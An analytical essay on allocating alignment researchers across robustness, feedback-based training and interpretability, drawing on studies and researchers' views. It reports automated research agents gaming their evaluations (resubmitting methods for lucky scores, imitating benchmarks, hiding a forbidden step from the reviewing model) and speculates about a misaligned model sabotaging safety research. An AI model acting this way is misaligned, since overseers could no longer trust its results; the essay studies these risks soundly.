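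Delaney and colleagues found both few papers and weak incentives in three other areas: deliberately building misaligned models to study them ("model organisms"), risks from interactions between AI systems, and designs that are safe from the start. Legal risk is one deterrent to building misaligned models, because a company that has demonstrated how its products might be unsafe is more likely to be found negligent if they later cause harm. On this analysis, outside funders have more reason to support those three areas than robustness or interpretability in general. But Delaney and colleagues did not assess how promising each area was, and they said their study could not identify good funding opportunities on its own.

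### Who else does the work, and who could

Work done outside the companies also counts if developers can use it. If 1% of the 4,406 papers in Toner and Acharya's largest robustness group helped to protect evaluators, that would add 44 papers to the companies' 10 on robustness. Robustness might then no longer be the smallest field, though a fair comparison would also add useful outside work on feedback and interpretability.

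A company researcher may be most valuable on problems that need access to private training runs and reward models, even if many people elsewhere already work in the same field. Delaney and colleagues suggest that outside funders could also support different approaches from the companies, so that safety does not depend on just one.

The benefit of moving effort between fields also depends on how well researchers' skills transfer. In the equal-importance example, the next unit of effort is worth 1.9 times as much in robustness as in interpretability. An interpretability researcher who moved to robustness would therefore have to keep at least 53% of her productivity for the move to be worthwhile. Someone moving from feedback would need to keep only 32%. New recruits who have not yet specialised lose less, so a laboratory can probably change its mix of research with less lost productivity by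 hiring than by transferring staff.

### The pull of measurable progress

Researchers like to work where they can tell whether they are succeeding. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike listed areas of alignment research that already have a measure of progress. Scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and unsupervised elicitation use a metric called "performance gap recovered". Work on aligning production models uses automated auditing, and control uses automated red-teaming, in which AI systems attack the safeguards. For other areas, he suggested writing a scoring guide, optimising against it and refining it until it is hard to game.

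The list does not include interpretability or the robustness of reward models, although the experiments on over-optimisation show that researchers can measure reward-model robustness in a laboratory.

A good measure makes a field more tractable, because researchers find their mistakes sooner. But a measure can also make a field look more tractable than it is, as the standard scores for sparse autoencoders did. Before adding people because a score is rising, a laboratory needs evidence that the score reflects something that matters for safety.

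No score shows how researchers should be divided between fields. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes steering a body of research as a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century without good evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

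Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, since an overconfident safety assessment might lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake. Similarly, a laboratory that assigned too few researchers to a field might learn this only from a failure too serious to correct.

Asking narrower questions would partly help. Each team could name the project it would drop if it lost one person and the project it would start if it gained one, and people from other teams could compare these projects. Anthropic's alignment managers answered a similar question when they said how many staff they would give up to keep their AI assistants. The teams' answers would still be judgements, and teams would have an incentive to overstate the value of their own projects, but the answers would address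 the effect of adding or losing one researcher.

### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems can now do some alignment research cheaply, which could make human effort more valuable elsewhere. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy, hallucination, jailbreaks, prompt injection and reward hacking, so the work covered parts of both feedback-based training and robustness.

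Five AI agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent it to a separate evaluator. For each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator calculated

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score),

where 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which counts as zero if the model fails to improve on any one benchmark. They could read one another's results, but they could not copy answers from a stronger model or use a method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

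For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and automated audits with Petri found less of the unwanted behaviour in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Thirty runs in which agents started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which they chose their own direction.

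The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. Researchers at leading laboratories might also have done better than the people in this comparison.

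An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a human researcher cost $150. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, excluding GPUs, compared with $1,200 for one person working eight hours. In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data raised the model's alignment score to 65%, while the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The agent was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, so the result probably overstates how much of the normal training it could replace.

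If agents did nine times as much work on feedback as people now do, total effort there would rise tenfold and, under logarithmic returns, the next researcher's work would be worth a tenth as much as before. If the two fields are equally important and only feedback work is automated, the next researcher would be worth 31 times as much in robustness as in feedback, up from 3.1 times. But jailbreaks and prompt injection were among the ten failures, so agents can also do some robustness work. Automation would probably mainly move people from measured failures to unmeasured ones within each field.

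Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. Agents have nothing to optimise if nobody has built a benchmark for a failure. Some failures may also appear only when a model works on its own for days, which would make each experiment slow. Finding new failures and turning them into reliable tests therefore looks like a good use of human time, whichever field the work belongs to.

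Automation also makes it more important to have evaluators that are hard to fool, because the automated researcher is trying to raise a score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result. Some agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the model that reviewed their plans. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

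Bowkis and colleagues are much less optimistic about handing agents research that has no reliable score. They expect the mistakes that survive review to be the ones people are least able to spot, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. They also think existing oversight methods lack a good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. This is an argument for more human work on scalable oversight. It doesn't conflict with the results of Chen and colleagues, who chose failures with established benchmarks partly because Bowkis and colleagues had explained why other tasks would be dangerous to automate.

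### Where researchers would put the next person

In March 2026 the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough for the higher stakes. He listed adversarial robustness, dishonesty and reward hacking as unsolved problems. He also rejected the idea that current alignment is good enough for an automated researcher to solve the rest. He thought AI could help with the many rounds of experiments still needed but would not be a "magic bullet", and that companies would meanwhile keep deploying AI in more dangerous settings.

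Barak's essay is good evidence that robustness still matters, but it doesn't show that robustness needs the next researcher more than the other fields do. His own research is mainly about getting models to follow instructions faithfully. He wanted ways to turn more computing power into better intent-following, honesty, monitoring and alignment among many agents, a list that spans the three fields.

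Evan Hubinger put interpretability first on his list of needs. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) argues that today's failures are easy ones because people can recognise them and check whether a fix works. He was most worried about training models to pursue long-term goals, such as running a business, because this could reward them for acquiring resources and power. Two years earlier, he had put the chance of this leading to catastrophe at 20–25%.

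Hubinger expects behaviour to become harder to judge as models improve. A more capable model can act better in a test, but he sees no clear reason why it should be better at not thinking about the test. Researchers might therefore still be able to use interpretability to check whether a fix had worked when they could no longer judge by behaviour. He listed model organisms second, because researchers who have built the misalignment themselves know what a successful fix should remove, and scalable oversight third. He didn't say that the order was a ranking, and adversarial robustness had no entry of its own.

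His case for interpretability is plausible, but it depends on developers not training models against the internal evidence. Heavy training against probes could make internal monitoring harder too.

Hubinger supports automating alignment research but thinks people must still work on the hard problems. They can't give an automated researcher useful feedback on problems they have never studied, and aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of those problems first. People may also run out of time if they leave these problems until the end. On this view, automating work on known failures gives people more time for the harder problems.

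Barak and Hubinger also disagree about how well people can oversee current models. Hubinger wrote that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing their behavior directly. A few months later, Barak thought models had arguably passed the point where human supervision could be both reliable and scalable, and that developers were managing because models could monitor one another with little sign of collusion. If Barak is right, developers already depend on AI evaluators and urgently need them to be robust, whereas Hubinger's view leaves some time to build better oversight before anyone has to rely on it.

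Garriga-Alonso, who had quit his own safety job, agreed that Anthropic's work was valuable. In the discussion of Hubinger's essay, he wrote that it would be terrible if everyone quit at once, but that current investment seemed to be working and people outside Anthropic should do something else. He was distinguishing the value of the whole field from the value of adding more work to it. Even so, he considered interpretability and model organisms the more tractable and useful items on Hubinger's list. He was also enthusiastic about training against probes, partly because of FAR.AI's study of lie detectors, although the study's results were encouraging only under the right conditions.

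Hubinger agreed that the current level of investment was working for now. He worried that a misaligned model could sabotage safety research and align its successor to itself. He also expected the capability gap between successive models to widen, making it harder for each model to supervise the next. Another participant replied that Epoch's index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, which suggests a constant gap. Today's effort may remain adequate for longer if the gap stays constant, but if it widens, research that takes years to produce results needs more people before the problem becomes visible.

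FAR.AI's researchers applied the three criteria most directly in 2023. They considered robustness important but not neglected, with low to medium tractability, and knew of few neglected and tractable projects that might solve it before transformative AI. Their tractability estimate now looks too low for filters that protect a chatbot from misuse, given Anthropic's later results with its classifiers, but there is much less reason to revise it for reward models under long training. Their preference for fault-tolerant alignment is still sensible, because robustness matters a great deal but direct work on it progresses slowly.

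People also disagree about how much risk these fields could still remove. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment made no further progress. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. If Dalrymple is right, an additional alignment researcher is less valuable in every field, which is no reason to prefer one field to another. Greenblatt's view is a reason to hire more people, and moving researchers out of oversight would then be less important.

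Some critics think all three fields miss the hard part, because making current products behave well is a different problem from making sure that a far more intelligent system will stay aligned as it changes. One alternative is agent foundations, which tries to define concepts such as agency and optimisation rigorously enough to design safe systems from first principles. Delaney and colleagues classify agent foundations as safety by design, a category with only 2 of the companies' 80 papers.

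If these critics are right, agent foundations is extremely important and extremely neglected. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long one of its main proponents, has moved away from it after becoming "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in the time available. The institute had strong reasons to hope the work was tractable, so its judgement weakens the case for moving many researchers into agent foundations, although it does not show that oversight, robustness and interpretability will be enough.
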